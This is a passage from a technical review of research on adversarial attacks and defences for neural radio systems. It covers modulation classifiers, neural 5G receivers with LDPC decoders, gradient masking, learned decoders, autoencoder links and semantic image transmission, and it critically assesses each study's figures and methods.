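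At high SNR, this arrangement reached about 76% accuracy without an attack and about 60% under FGSM. VT-CNN2 alone fell to 10% under the strongest of these attacks. The gain was only 8% against DeepFool, which wasn't used in training. Training on DeepFool perturbations raised accuracy against that attack to 57%. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who stole the original classifier before it was retrained. They don't report an attack on the strength estimator, although fooling it would send a signal to the wrong classifier.

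Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid training on attacks altogether. They place a denoising network in front of the classifier and train it on clean signals mixed with Gaussian noise:

mixture = *t* · signal + (1 − *t*) · noise

The network learns to recover the signal given the mixture and the value of *t*. In use, it receives the antenna's input with *t* fixed at 0.85, which corresponds to 15% of the amplitude being noise, and replaces that input with the most plausible clean signal. A lower *t* removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. Without an attack, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time at *t* = 0.9, 70.0% at 0.85 and 37.7% at 0.7.

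They tested it on RML2018.01A, a newer dataset with 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per recording, at an SNR of 10 dB. The baseline is a classifier adversarially trained on PGD perturbations. The table gives the accuracy under each attack at its strongest setting. Baseline figures marked "at most" are calculated from the smallest relative improvement that Liu and colleagues report.

| Attack | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
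|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 63.5% |
| PGD | 37.1% | at most 30.8% |
| BIM | 35.4% | at most 29.1% |
| Momentum method | 22.8% | at most 22.0% |
| AutoAttack | 37.8% | at most 26.5% |
| DeepFool | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.3% | 32.1% |
| NES (no gradients) | 43.0% | at most 33.3% |

The denoiser performs better in every row, and training it took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor instead of 14.7. Its advantage is smallest against the momentum method, whose perturbations also transfer best between image classifiers.

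However, the ranking of the attacks by damage is suspicious. AutoAttack combines four methods, two of them improved versions of PGD, and should do at least as much damage as PGD. Here it did slightly less, and the difference was larger at the weakest setting, where accuracy was 46.7% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under PGD. This would make sense if Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations on the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. The results would then measure how well each perturbation survives denoising. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so a denoiser can easily undo it. Liu and colleagues report no attack that uses gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together.

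A real receiver may also receive signals unlike its training data. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) studied this problem together with adversarial attacks. They trained on the older dataset and tested on the newer one, using the seven modulations common to both. Their defence uses meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt quickly. In each round of training, a copy of the network trains on perturbations from one attack. The update to the original network then depends on how well the copy performs on further examples.

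They combined five attack methods with 11 substitute networks to produce the perturbations. They trained on 50 of the 55 combinations and tested on the other five. The attacker in this test never sees the defended network.

| Training on the older dataset | No adaptation | After adaptation with 10 labelled signals per modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial training | 34.0% | 48.0% |
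| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 60.9% |

The entries are accuracies under attack, and guessing would give 14.3%. Meta-learning clearly helped, both before and after adaptation. But the "unseen" attacks were only new pairings of methods and substitutes. Each method occurs in 11 combinations and only five combinations were held out, so the network had trained on every method with at least six substitutes. Owfi and colleagues don't report accuracy without an attack, so readers can't tell how much of the damage came from the perturbations and how much from the change of dataset.

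### Recognising transmitters and people

Signal classifiers can also identify individual devices. Two radios of the same model never transmit exactly the same wave, because their oscillators and amplifiers differ slightly. A fingerprint classifier learns these differences, for example to verify a device's claimed identity.

This changes the attacker's position. Someone who wants to pass for another device is the transmitter, and can add the perturbation before the signal leaves the antenna:

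*y* = *h*(*x* + δ) + *n*

When an attacker perturbs its own signal, the signal and the perturbation travel through the same channel, so the channel can't rotate one relative to the other. They also can't drift apart in time, and the attacker knows the signal in advance. Most of the obstacles in Kim and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' experiments therefore disappear, as they do for a transmitter that wants to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. The attacker's own hardware is still an obstacle, because its imperfections distort the perturbation and may be as large as the differences the perturbation is meant to imitate.

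Wi-Fi sensing infers a person's activity from changes in the radio channel. A Wi-Fi receiver measures the channel for every packet. When a person walks or falls, the reflections from their body change, and a neural network can infer the activity from the sequence of measurements. An attacker who interferes by radio has less freedom than one who can change each number in the stored measurements separately. A channel made up of a few short echoes varies smoothly from one subcarrier to the next, and a moving body changes it gradually from packet to packet. A perturbation that ignores these patterns may be impossible to produce by radio, or easy to recognise as false.

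Perturbations that obey such limits are a subset of all those within the same budget. Interference that is the same size at the model's input can therefore do no more damage than the worst perturbation added inside the device. BIM and PGD don't always find that worst perturbation, so the damage they cause may be below this maximum.

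## Neural receivers with an error-correcting decoder

A data receiver passes its output to an error-correcting decoder, which can repair many of the receiver's mistakes, whereas a signal classifier's label is its final output. The decoder also makes the receiver harder to test, because computing an attack's gradient requires backpropagating through the decoder.

### From samples to bit confidences

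The decoder's input is a confidence for each bit, expressed as a log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

*L* = ln( P(bit = 0) / P(bit = 1) )

The sign of a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) gives the more likely value of the bit, and its size gives the confidence. For example, an LLR of 2 means the bit is 0 with 88% probability, and an LLR of −5 means it is 1 with 99.3% probability.

A conventional receiver calculates the LLRs in several stages, starting with channel estimation, while a neural receiver uses one network. *DeepRx* (Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen, 2020) describes a convolutional network that takes a whole grid of received samples and returns an LLR for every bit. In simulations with standard 5G channel models, the network outperformed conventional receivers. Honkala and his co-authors think most of the gain comes from its use of the data symbols. A conventional receiver estimates the channel from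 pilots alone, but the data symbols also contain information about the channel, because each must be one of a few known points.

Later versions are closer to practical use. *A Neural Receiver for 5G NR Multi-user MIMO* (Cammerer, Aït Aoudia and colleagues, 2023) presents a receiver that handles several users at once and comes within 1 dB of a strong conventional receiver with much less computation. *Design of a Standard-Compliant Real-Time Neural Receiver for 5G NR* (Wiesmayr, Cammerer and colleagues, 2024) cuts the processing time to under 1 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, with a loss of less than 0.7 dB, and describes the receiver as ready for a real-time 5G system.

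### How the decoder corrects errors

5G protects its data with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. The transmitter adds extra bits, chosen so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. Every bit belongs to a few of these groups, or checks. The receiver decodes by belief propagation, which repeats three steps:

1. Each bit sends its current LLR to its checks, leaving out whatever the receiving check contributed to it.
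2. Each check works out what the other bits in its group imply about each bit, and sends that back as a message.
3. Each bit adds the incoming messages to its original LLR.

In a group of three bits, two of which have the LLRs *a* and *b*, the check's message to the third is

message = 2 tanh⁻¹( tanh(*a*/2) · tanh(*b*/2) )

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, both bits are probably 0, so the third is probably 0 as well, because the number of ones must be even. The message is 1.7, which indicates slightly less confidence than the weaker of the two LLRs. If noise had given the third bit a wrong LLR of −1, adding the message would raise it to 0.7, and the decoder would read the bit correctly.

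Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes*, treated this procedure as a neural network in which each round of messages is a pair of layers. Software can then compute gradients through the decoder, even if none of its parts are learned. The researchers used the gradients to train weights for the messages, which improved decoding by up to 1.5 dB. An attacker can use the same gradients to look for a harmful input.

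### A hundred steps, and no better than noise

Saini and colleagues tried this on two simulated base-station receivers, NeuralReceiver from NVIDIA's Sionna simulation software (4.86 million parameters) and a reduced DeepRx (0.64 million). Each block carries 1,392 data bits, which the LDPC code expands to 2,784, and the decoder runs for ten rounds. The attacker knows the whole receiver and adds a perturbation to the samples at the receiver's two antennas.

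The standard attack maximises the cross-entropy between the decoded bits and the true bits, which rises as the receiver assigns less probability to the true bits. It uses 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of which backpropagates through all ten decoding rounds and then through the neural network. Saini and colleagues compared this attack with a single gradient step and with Gaussian noise of equal power.

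The three perturbations produced almost identical curves of block error rate (BLER). Up to a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −8 dB, none of them raised the BLER above its level without an attack. At 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the signal, all three caused errors in nearly every block. Someone who tested no further could reasonably have concluded that the receivers were robust and that the decoder was correcting the network's errors.

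### Where the gradient disappears

Saini and colleagues instead diagnosed gradient masking, meaning that damaging inputs exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. They attribute this to the tanh in the check's message, which is almost flat when LLRs are large, as they are in good reception. Its slope is 1 at zero but only 0.00018 at 5, which is its input when the LLR is 10. The gradient passes through such functions once per round, so it can shrink each time.

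They measured the length of the gradient at the clean input, averaged over ten random channels:

| Where the loss is measured | NeuralReceiver | DeepRx |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decoder | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |
| After all ten rounds | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁹ |

With NeuralReceiver, the gradient fell from about 10⁻³ after the first decoding round to 10⁻⁷ after the fifth, and stayed there. With DeepRx, the gradient reached its lowest level after the fourth round. The two networks differ in design and size, and both have gradients that haven't vanished before the decoder, so the decoder must be causing the drop. Designers of learned decoders had already met this problem in training. *Learning to Decode Protograph LDPC Codes* (2021) describes vanishing gradients in decoders with 25 or 50 rounds, and describes training them one round at a time to avoid the problem.

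PGD here rescales every gradient to the same length before taking a step, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop this attack. The gradient's direction must also have become useless, plausibly because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the tanh for an LLR above about 18 rounds to exactly 1, so its computed slope is zero.

The tanh may not be the whole explanation. The inverse tanh in the same formula is steepest where the tanh is flattest, so their slopes largely cancel in exact arithmetic. If *a* and *b* are equal and large, raising one by a small amount still raises the message by about half that amount. The loss could also contribute. For a correctly decoded bit with an LLR of size *L*, the slope of the cross-entropy is roughly e^−*L*, which is 10⁻⁷ at *L* = 16 and 10⁻⁹ at *L* = 21. Successful decoding increases the size of the LLRs from round to round, so this slope would shrink in much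 the same pattern.

The measurements can't separate these two causes, because every loss computed after the decoder is a cross-entropy. Testing a different loss on the decoder's final output would help tell them apart. Masking is the right diagnosis in either case, but there might be a simpler remedy than bypassing the decoder.

Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues (2024) point out in *PyJama* that cross-entropy suits a designer who wants few errors but not an attacker who wants many, because a single confidently wrong bit can make it arbitrarily large. To study how a jammer would divide its power over time, they instead used the average absolute error of the bits after each decoding round.

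### Two losses that avoid the problem

Saini and colleagues repeated the attack with two other losses. The first sums the cross-entropy after every decoding round, as Nachmani's group had done for training. The late rounds still contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the early rounds determine the direction of each step.

The second loss uses only the LLRs that the network hands to the decoder:

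loss = average over all bits of max(0, 2 − *sL*)

Here *s* is +1 if the true bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1, so *sL* is positive when the network's decision is correct. A bit with *sL* = 5 adds nothing to the loss, one with *sL* = 1 adds 1, and a wrong bit with *sL* = −3 adds 5. The attack therefore concentrates on bits that are wrong or barely correct. It keeps making *sL* more negative for wrong bits, which makes them harder for the decoder to repair. The attack does not compute gradients through the decoder, although the decoder still runs when the errors are counted.

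On the channels for which the attacker computed them, the perturbations from both losses gave a BLER of about 1 at every power tested, down to −12 dB. No transmitter could achieve this worst case, because the search uses the block's exact channel, noise and data bits.

The more realistic test applies the finished perturbations to channels that the attacker has not seen. The BLERs there were:

| Receiver | Loss | −12 dB PSR | −4 dB PSR |
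|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | Every round | 0.014% | 77% |
| NeuralReceiver | Before the decoder | 23% | 76% |
| DeepRx | Every round | 0.0014% | 54% |
| DeepRx | Before the decoder | 3% | 72% |

At −8 dB, attacks using the loss computed before the decoder caused a block error rate (BLER) of 63% on NeuralReceiver and 29% on DeepRx. The DeepRx figure is about 10,000 times its BLER under noise.

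Gaussian noise needed a PSR of −1.5 dB to destroy half of NeuralReceiver's blocks, while the attack using the every-round loss needed −5 dB and the attack using the loss before the decoder needed −10 dB. The best attack therefore needed about a seventh of the power of the Gaussian noise, and its perturbation was about a third as strong as the noise already present in the receiver. DeepRx withstood 1 to 3 dB more power.

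These results show that a failed iterative attack does not prove that a receiver is robust, even when the attacker has the full model and takes 100 steps. At −8 dB, the standard attack did no visible damage on unseen channels, but perturbations of the same power could stop more than half of NeuralReceiver's blocks. This difference is stronger evidence of masking than the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, which Popovic and colleagues showed to be inconclusive.

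The paper gives same-channel results only for the two new losses, and its curves for the standard attack are for unseen channels. The every-round loss almost always succeeded on known channels, but at −12 dB it did almost no damage on unseen ones. The standard attack might also have done better on the channels it was computed for. Its tiny gradients make this unlikely, but a same-channel error rate would have shown whether it did.

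### How much of the damage is due to the neural network

The attacker did not know where the pilots were, but the perturbations computed before the decoder still concentrated on them. Pilots occupy the same places in every block, so an attack on them can carry over from one channel to another.

Conventional receivers depend on pilots too. Ulbricht and colleagues let a simulated jammer learn how to distribute its power against conventional receivers, and with a single user it put most of its power on the pilots. In a test with four users and an LDPC code, the learned jammer raised the BLER to as much as 90%, while a jammer of equal power that spread its energy evenly caused a BLER of about 7%. A learned jammer can therefore be much more effective than evenly spread noise even when the receiver has no neural network.

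Saini and colleagues' Gaussian control also spreads its power evenly over the grid, but the receiver that Cammerer and colleagues built has pilots in only two of 14 time slots. A perturbation that put all its energy on the pilots would have seven times its average power there, raising a PSR of −10 dB to about −1.5 dB. Noise confined to the pilots would have been a fairer control, and a conventional receiver with the same decoder would have shown how much the network adds to the weakness. The study by Saini and colleagues includes neither, so although it shows that the standard attack missed serious weaknesses, it doesn't show that neural receivers are more fragile than conventional ones.

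An earlier experiment supports the view that the decoder, not the network, hides the gradient. In *AIR*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023) attacked DeepReceiver, a single network that replaces the entire receiver, including the decoder, and outputs the data bits directly. DeepReceiver contains no belief propagation, and ordinary gradient attacks worked on it. Even an attacker who knew neither the model nor the current signal could raise the share of wrong bits above 10%.

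### What a transmitter would face

Saini and colleagues add the perturbation at the antennas with perfect timing. They describe their result as a weakness of the receiver model, not as an attack that someone could carry out by radio. In practice, the attacker's channel would limit which perturbations could reach the antennas, and the receiver might be able to measure that channel.

The two receiving antennas make this harder still. The simulated attacker chooses 3,584 complex numbers independently, 1,792 for each antenna. An attacker with one transmitting antenna sends the same waveform to both, so once the attacker has chosen what reaches the first, the channel determines what reaches the second. A receiver can also use several antennas to cancel interference from one direction. In simulations by Ulbricht and colleagues, a base station with 16 antennas canceled interference from an ordinary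 jammer, though less well when the jammer moved.

The results also cover only one type of channel, one modulation scheme (QPSK) and one noise level. Saini and colleagues chose good reception because it masks gradients most strongly, and they argue that the attack must also work in poorer reception. It probably would, but random noise also does more harm there, so the attack's advantage over noise could be smaller.

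### Learned decoders

The decoder can also be a neural network. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) tested two transformer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, and in some experiments a third learned decoder, DDECC, which removes noise step by step. Their setup is much simpler than a 5G receiver's, with short codes, one bit per symbol, and Gaussian noise but no fading.

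ECCT and CrossMPT take two inputs, the magnitude of each received sample and a list of the parity checks that fail. To compile that list, the software first rounds every sample to 0 or 1, and this step gives the attacker no useful gradient. Lei and colleagues got around this by averaging the gradient over many copies of the signal, each with a little random noise added.

The perturbations were computed on ECCT and then tried on every decoder. The table shows how many blocks in a million each decoder got wrong, for a code that turns 60 data bits into 121, at the highest SNR tested. Sum-product is the belief propagation described above, and min-sum is an approximation of it that needs less computation.

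| Decoder | No attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 91 | 280 | 1,250 | 59,000 |
| CrossMPT | 59 | 260 | 1,100 | 18,000 |
| DDECC | 71 | 310 | 1,050 | 14,000 |
| Min-sum | 500 | 530 | 590 | 770 |
| Sum-product | 67 | 71 | 91 | 100 |

ECCT made about 200 times as many errors under PGD as under random noise of the same nominal size, which is clear evidence of an adversarial effect. The perturbations also transferred well to the other two learned decoders. PGD computed on CrossMPT itself caused about 33,000 errors per million, less than twice as many as the perturbations transferred from ECCT.

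Lei and colleagues suggest that this fragility may be a trade-off for better decoding. Without an attack, however, ECCT did worse than sum-product on this code, and CrossMPT did only slightly better. CrossMPT's gain was much larger on a polar code (another family used in 5G) with 64 data bits in each 128-bit block, where it got 100 blocks in a million wrong, compared with about 1,500 for sum-product.

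The size of the perturbations is uncertain. The formula limits their norm to a thousandth of the received signal's norm, so their energy is at most a millionth of the signal's, but the text gives the limit as a thousandth of the energy. Neither limit fits the results in the random-noise column. Adding weak Gaussian noise to stronger Gaussian noise only lowers the SNR slightly. At a thousandth of the signal's energy, the loss is about 0.02 dB, which should increase errors by less than 10%. But ECCT's errors tripled and CrossMPT's more than quadrupled, which would require added noise with between 1.5 and 3% of the signal's power.

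Noise that strong should also have at least doubled the errors of min-sum and sum-product, but theirs rose by only about 5%. The learned and classical decoders may therefore have received perturbations of different sizes, which weakens the comparison between them but not the comparison between PGD and random noise on the same decoder.

Lei and colleagues tested the classical decoders in the last two rows only with perturbations computed on ECCT, so those rows measure how well an attack on a learned decoder transfers. Even with equal perturbations, they wouldn't show that classical decoders are robust. An attack computed directly on sum-product would have to follow gradients through the same kind of decoder that made the standard attack on neural receivers fail, so a failure of plain PGD there would be little evidence of robustness. For classical systems, *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness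 of Semantic Communication* (2026) instead uses the structure of the parity checks to find the bits whose errors spread most easily.

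## Learned codes compared with classical codes under attack

Lei and colleagues' experiments leave open whether learned or classical decoders are more robust to attack. Published comparisons also give conflicting results for systems in which neural networks replace both the transmitter's code and the receiver's decoder. One such system, for very short messages, did worse under attack than a classical code, while another, for images, withstood more than ten times as much attack power as a classical system.

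### Transmitters and receivers trained together

In an autoencoder link, one neural network acts as the transmitter and another as the receiver. The transmitter turns a message into a short series of radio symbols, simulated noise distorts them, and the receiver guesses the message. Engineers train the two networks together to make as few wrong guesses as possible. Training determines how the signals are arranged, so nobody has to design a modulation format or an error-correcting code.

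Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked a small autoencoder link. It sends four bits at a time over seven channel uses, so the receiver is a classifier with 16 labels and an input of 14 real numbers. The attacker doesn't know which message is coming, so it needs a universal perturbation, meaning one designed to work whatever the message. Sadeghi and Larsson built one from ten random messages. Whenever the receiver still guessed correctly, they added roughly the smallest change that would make it wrong, and scaled the total back if it exceeded the power limit.

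Sadeghi and Larsson compared the autoencoder with a Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits. The classical transmitter sends each bit as +1 or −1 (a format called BPSK), and its receiver picks the most likely of the 16 codewords. Without an attack, the two links have about the same block error rate (BLER). Sadeghi and Larsson computed a perturbation on a fully connected autoencoder, shifted it randomly in time and used it against a convolutional autoencoder and the Hamming code.

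At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −6 dB, the autoencoder made more errors under the adversarial perturbation than under Gaussian noise of equal power. The Hamming code made about the same number of errors under both, and fewer than the autoencoder in each case. Sadeghi and Larsson concluded that the classical scheme is more robust.

Gaussian jamming only adds to the noise already in the receiver, so it should affect two links with the same error curve equally. The Hamming code's advantage under jamming is therefore unexpected and suggests that the links were not perfectly matched. The same mismatch may explain part of the code's advantage under the computed perturbation.

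### Attacking the Hamming code on its own terms

There is no particular reason to expect a perturbation computed on an autoencoder to harm a Hamming code, whose signals are arranged differently. A perturbation suited to the Hamming code is easy to work out by hand. The closest codewords differ in three of their seven bits. If the attacker moves those three symbols from ±1 to zero, the receiver can no longer tell the two codewords apart. This perturbation has three units of energy to the signal's seven, a PSR of −3.7 dB. At −6 dB, the attacker can move the symbols about three quarters of the way to zero, and noise may push them the rest of the way.

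An attacker who doesn't know the message can't always perturb the signal in the most damaging direction. But a fixed perturbation of three suitable symbols would still affect two of the 16 messages where they are most vulnerable. Sadeghi and Larsson didn't test such a perturbation. They showed that an attack on an autoencoder doesn't transfer to a Hamming code, which is a weaker result than showing that the Hamming code resists attack.

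*A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (Dong, Wang and Yao, 2021) used a weaker classical receiver, which decides each bit separately before correcting errors. Two wrong bits are enough to defeat it, so an attacker who knows the message needs only −5.4 dB. The autoencoder did better than this receiver without an attack but worse under attack.

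Dong and colleagues then trained the autoencoder's receiver against a second network that kept generating new perturbations. The retrained link made fewer errors than the classical one, both with and without an attack. Ordinary adversarial training also helped under attack, but it caused considerably more errors on clean signals. The way a learned link is trained can therefore reverse its ranking against a classical one. But they computed the perturbations for all the links on an autoencoder's decoder, so again they did not attack the classical code directly. The retrained network may not have been attacked through its own gradients either.

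Newer studies mostly compare attacks with one another. In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated four attackers, each targeting one of four receivers. Their generator succeeded more often than five other methods and changed the received signal least. It produced perturbations in 0.57 seconds on average, while the iterative methods took between 24 seconds and an hour. The results include neither a classical code nor random noise, so they provide little evidence about whether the learned link is unusually fragile.

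In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) included noise and searched for universal perturbations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most harmful candidates. For four bits over seven channel uses at −2 dB PSR, the resulting perturbation caused a BLER of about 20%, compared with 0.9% for Gaussian jamming. For three bits over five uses at −6 dB, the rates were about 0.1% and 0.001%.

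Their work also shows that searching for a perturbation can easily lead to an overestimate of its effect. In one test, the best perturbation seemed to cause errors in 68% of blocks during the search, but caused errors in only 24% on fresh noise, because the search had selected candidates that happened to suit the noise it used.

The evidence that attacks transfer between autoencoders is less convincing. At −6 dB PSR, a perturbation computed on one autoencoder raised the BLER of four others from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%. Ho and colleagues report no control test with random noise. At the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) they used, noise of equal power would lower the SNR by about 1.3 dB, enough to roughly triple the BLER of a comparable Hamming code. Ordinary interference could therefore account for most or all of the increase.

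### Images sent without bits

A conventional system compresses an image into bits and then adds an error-correcting code. Semantic communication aims to deliver the content that matters rather than reproduce every bit. Its standard method is deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), in which an encoder network maps pixels directly to radio symbols and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the received signal. Engineers train both networks through a simulated noisy channel.

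An image sent with DeepJSCC gets gradually worse as noise increases. An image sent with classical codes keeps the same quality until the error-correcting code fails, and then the quality collapses, which engineers call the cliff effect.

In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that semantic systems inherit the fragility of neural networks. They searched for the least attack power needed to raise each system's error to a fixed target. The attacker knows the whole system and the received signal, including its noise, and can tailor the perturbation to each transmission.

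One task is to send colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in 768 symbols. The classical system combines BPG, a modern image compressor, with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. The target is a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 15 dB, which means a typical error of 18% of the full brightness range. In the other task, a phone sends channel feedback to a base station with 32 antennas, and the target error is −16 dB, or 2.5% of the channel's power.

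| Task | SNR | Power to break classical system | Power to break semantic system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 12 dB | 0.0075 | 0.11 | 14 |
| Channel feedback | 10 dB | 0.031 | 0.5 | 16 |

The powers appear to be averages per symbol for a signal with a power of 1. If so, the image figures correspond to a PSR of −21 dB for the classical system and −10 dB for the semantic one. The receiver's noise is at −12 dB, so the classical system failed under a perturbation much weaker than the noise, while the semantic system failed only under one stronger than the noise.

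The channel-feedback comparison may be unfair. The classical phone sends 256 coefficients of eight bits each, or 2,048 bits. This takes more than 600 symbols even with the most efficient listed setting, whereas the semantic system uses 256. Either the two links had different bandwidths or the paper's description is incomplete.

### The smoothness argument

Zhang, Shao and colleagues attribute the semantic system's strength to a smooth decoder. The Lipschitz constant *G* measures this smoothness. If the received signal moves by a distance *d*, the decoder's output moves by at most *Gd*.

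Let *N* be the number of symbols and σ² the variance of the noise on each. The noise then has a typical length of √(*N*σ²) and moves the output by up to *G*√(*N*σ²). An attacker with total power ρ can move it by up to *G*√ρ more. To raise the squared error, summed over all pixels, to the target *D*\*, these two movements together have to cover a distance of √*D*\*:

*G*√(*N*σ²) + *G*√ρ ≥ √*D*\*

Solving for ρ gives the least power that could possibly be enough:

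ρ\* ≥ (√*D*\*/*G* − √(*N*σ²))²

With *D*\* = 100, *N*σ² = 4 and *G* = 2, the attacker needs at least (5 − 2)² = 9 units of power. With *G* = 4, the minimum falls to 0.25. A smoother decoder (smaller *G*) therefore raises the minimum power the attacker needs.

The formula holds only for *G* up to 5, where the expression inside the brackets reaches zero. The minimum there is correctly zero, because noise alone might already reach the target. The minimum stays zero for any larger *G*, but at *G* = 10 the formula gives (1 − 2)² = 1, which would wrongly mean that a more sensitive decoder is safer.

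In the image experiment, the target error summed over all 3,072 numbers is about 97, and the noise energy at 12 dB is about 48. The formula is therefore informative only if *G* is below about 1.4. The paper gives no measured value of *G*, so readers cannot check whether the bound explains the 14-fold difference.

The next step in the argument is the claim that training on noisy signals forces the decoder to be smooth. Zhang, Shao and colleagues derive it from an upper limit on the distortion *D*₀ without an attack:

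*D*₀ ≤ *N*σ²*G*²

By the inequality, a decoder with a small *G* must have low distortion. The inequality also allows a decoder with a large *G* to have low distortion, as long as the noise rarely points in the directions to which the decoder is most sensitive. The paper's conclusion that low distortion requires a small *G* therefore doesn't follow from the inequality.

Training on noise limits a decoder's average sensitivity over all directions, but an attacker looks for the direction of greatest sensitivity. Suppose a linear decoder multiplies each of its two inputs by 1. Noise of variance σ² on each input causes an average squared error of 2σ². Another decoder multiplies one input by √2 and ignores the other. Its error from noise is the same, but an attacker who perturbs the sensitive input needs only half the power to cause the same error as in the first decoder. With 768 inputs, the difference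 in power could in principle be a factor of 768, although a decoder that ignored all inputs but one would be useless.

The inequality itself assumes that the decoder would rebuild every image perfectly if there were no noise, which is unrealistic because compressing 3,072 numbers into 768 symbols normally loses some detail. A decoder that returned the same grey picture for every signal would have *G* = 0, and the inequality would wrongly put its distortion at zero.

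The derivation also treats the decoder as linear around the received signal, which is doubtful for a perturbation that ruins the image. If *G* limits the stretch everywhere, the bound on attack power doesn't need this approximation, because it follows from adding distances, as above. The approximation would matter if someone estimated *G* only from the decoder's slopes at clean signals.

### How smooth trained decoders are

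In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper limit on *G* for image decoders by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The limit was 215.6 for their largest decoder, trained on signals with random noise levels. Further training with a penalty on this product lowered the limit to 25.5 while preserving image quality.

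Multiplying the layers' limits can greatly overstate *G*, because the directions that one layer stretches most may not be the ones that the next stretches most. *G* may therefore have been much smaller than 215.6 from the start. But the experiment shows that the limit could be made much lower than noisy training alone had made it, which counts against the claim that noisy training forces smoothness.

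The penalty also made useful guarantees possible. Le and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the average pixel error for any disturbance within a stated range around the transmitted symbols. Before the extra training, this limit was above 1 at every noise level tested, so it guaranteed nothing for pixels between 0 and 1. Afterwards it was as low as 0.08. In a test with two small radios, the largest error was 0.082 and the guaranteed limit was 0.128. That test involved ordinary channel disturbances, but the guarantee also covers an attacker whose perturbation stays within the range.

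Liu and colleagues' attack on CsiNet partly supports the smoothness argument, because it did less damage to the network trained with more noise. But the protection was far from complete, since a perturbation with only a hundredth of the power of the training noise still raised that network's error eightfold.

### What the measured attack powers depend on

The experiments could still be right if the theory is incomplete. Their result depends heavily on how much quality loss the attacker aims for, because the two systems degrade differently. Once the LDPC code fails, the classical image is ruined, so the attacker needs about the same power for a modest loss of quality as for a severe one. A semantic image loses quality gradually, and a modest loss takes much less power.

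As a rough estimate, suppose the semantic system delivers images at 27 dB without an attack and its error grows linearly with the length of the perturbation. Lowering the quality to 22 dB would then take about one fifteenth of the power needed to lower it to 15 dB. Attacking the classical system would take almost as much power as before, so its 14-fold disadvantage would disappear. A 15 dB target measures how hard it is to ruin an image, which naturally favors a system that degrades gradually.

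The attack searches may also have differed in quality. For the classical system, Zhang, Shao and colleagues used the structure of the LDPC code to identify vulnerable bits in advance, then moved the received symbols towards values that leave the decoder less certain. At 12 dB, with QPSK and a rate-5/6 code, this attack needed a third of the power of one that learned by trial and error where to add noise. For the semantic system, they followed the gradient of the image error in small steps until the error reached the target.

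Each measured power is the lowest that the search found, so the true minimum for either system could be lower by an unknown amount. The search on the semantic system may not have been thorough. The Carlini–Wagner attack explicitly minimises the size of the perturbation, yet it needed much more power than the simple gradient method. If it had started from the gradient method's perturbation, it could have kept that better result. Its higher power suggests that it was badly tuned, so the comparison gives little evidence that the gradient method came close to the minimum.

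The comparison also counts a failed LDPC block as a lost image, though a real receiver can detect most such failures with a checksum and ask for the data again, which takes extra time. A semantic receiver has no bits to check, so it may pass on a damaged image without warning.

### Perturbations inside the transmitter

An attacker can also target a semantic system before the signal is transmitted. Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, perturbed images before encoding and then classified the reconstructed images. Their defences improved accuracy under PGD by up to 38 percentage points over an undefended system. Some of the accuracy loss they prevented isn't specific to learned links, because a classifier might also mislabel an altered image that a classical link delivered faithfully.

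*Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) compares PGD attacks at three points inside a semantic transmitter for text. The network turns each word into an embedding of 128 numbers. An encoder combines these into another 128 numbers per word, and a further step compresses them to 16 for transmission. The attacks could change each number by at most 0.3.

They measured the damage with BLEU-1, a score based on how many of the received words match the original, where 1 is perfect. On speeches from the European Parliament at an SNR of 9 dB, the score fell to 0.71 when they attacked the embeddings and to 0.10 when they attacked the encoder's output. When they attacked after compression, it fell by only about 0.04, to 0.96.

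The attack after compression is the closest to an attack by radio. If the limit of 0.3 applies to symbols of unit power, the PSR is about −10.5 dB, slightly below the noise. Such a perturbation did little harm, which fits the finding that semantic systems can be robust over the air. But attacks with the same limit aren't necessarily equally strong, because the limit allows eight times the total energy with 128 numbers per word as with 16. Each PGD step was also larger than the limit itself, so PGD may have missed more damaging perturbations.

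Slim and colleagues then retrained the system on attacks against one point at a time. The table gives BLEU-1 scores on the same speeches, and some scores are calculated from the changes the team reported.

| Trained against attacks on | Change without an attack | Embeddings attacked | Encoder output attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | −0.09 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Encoder output | −0.26 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

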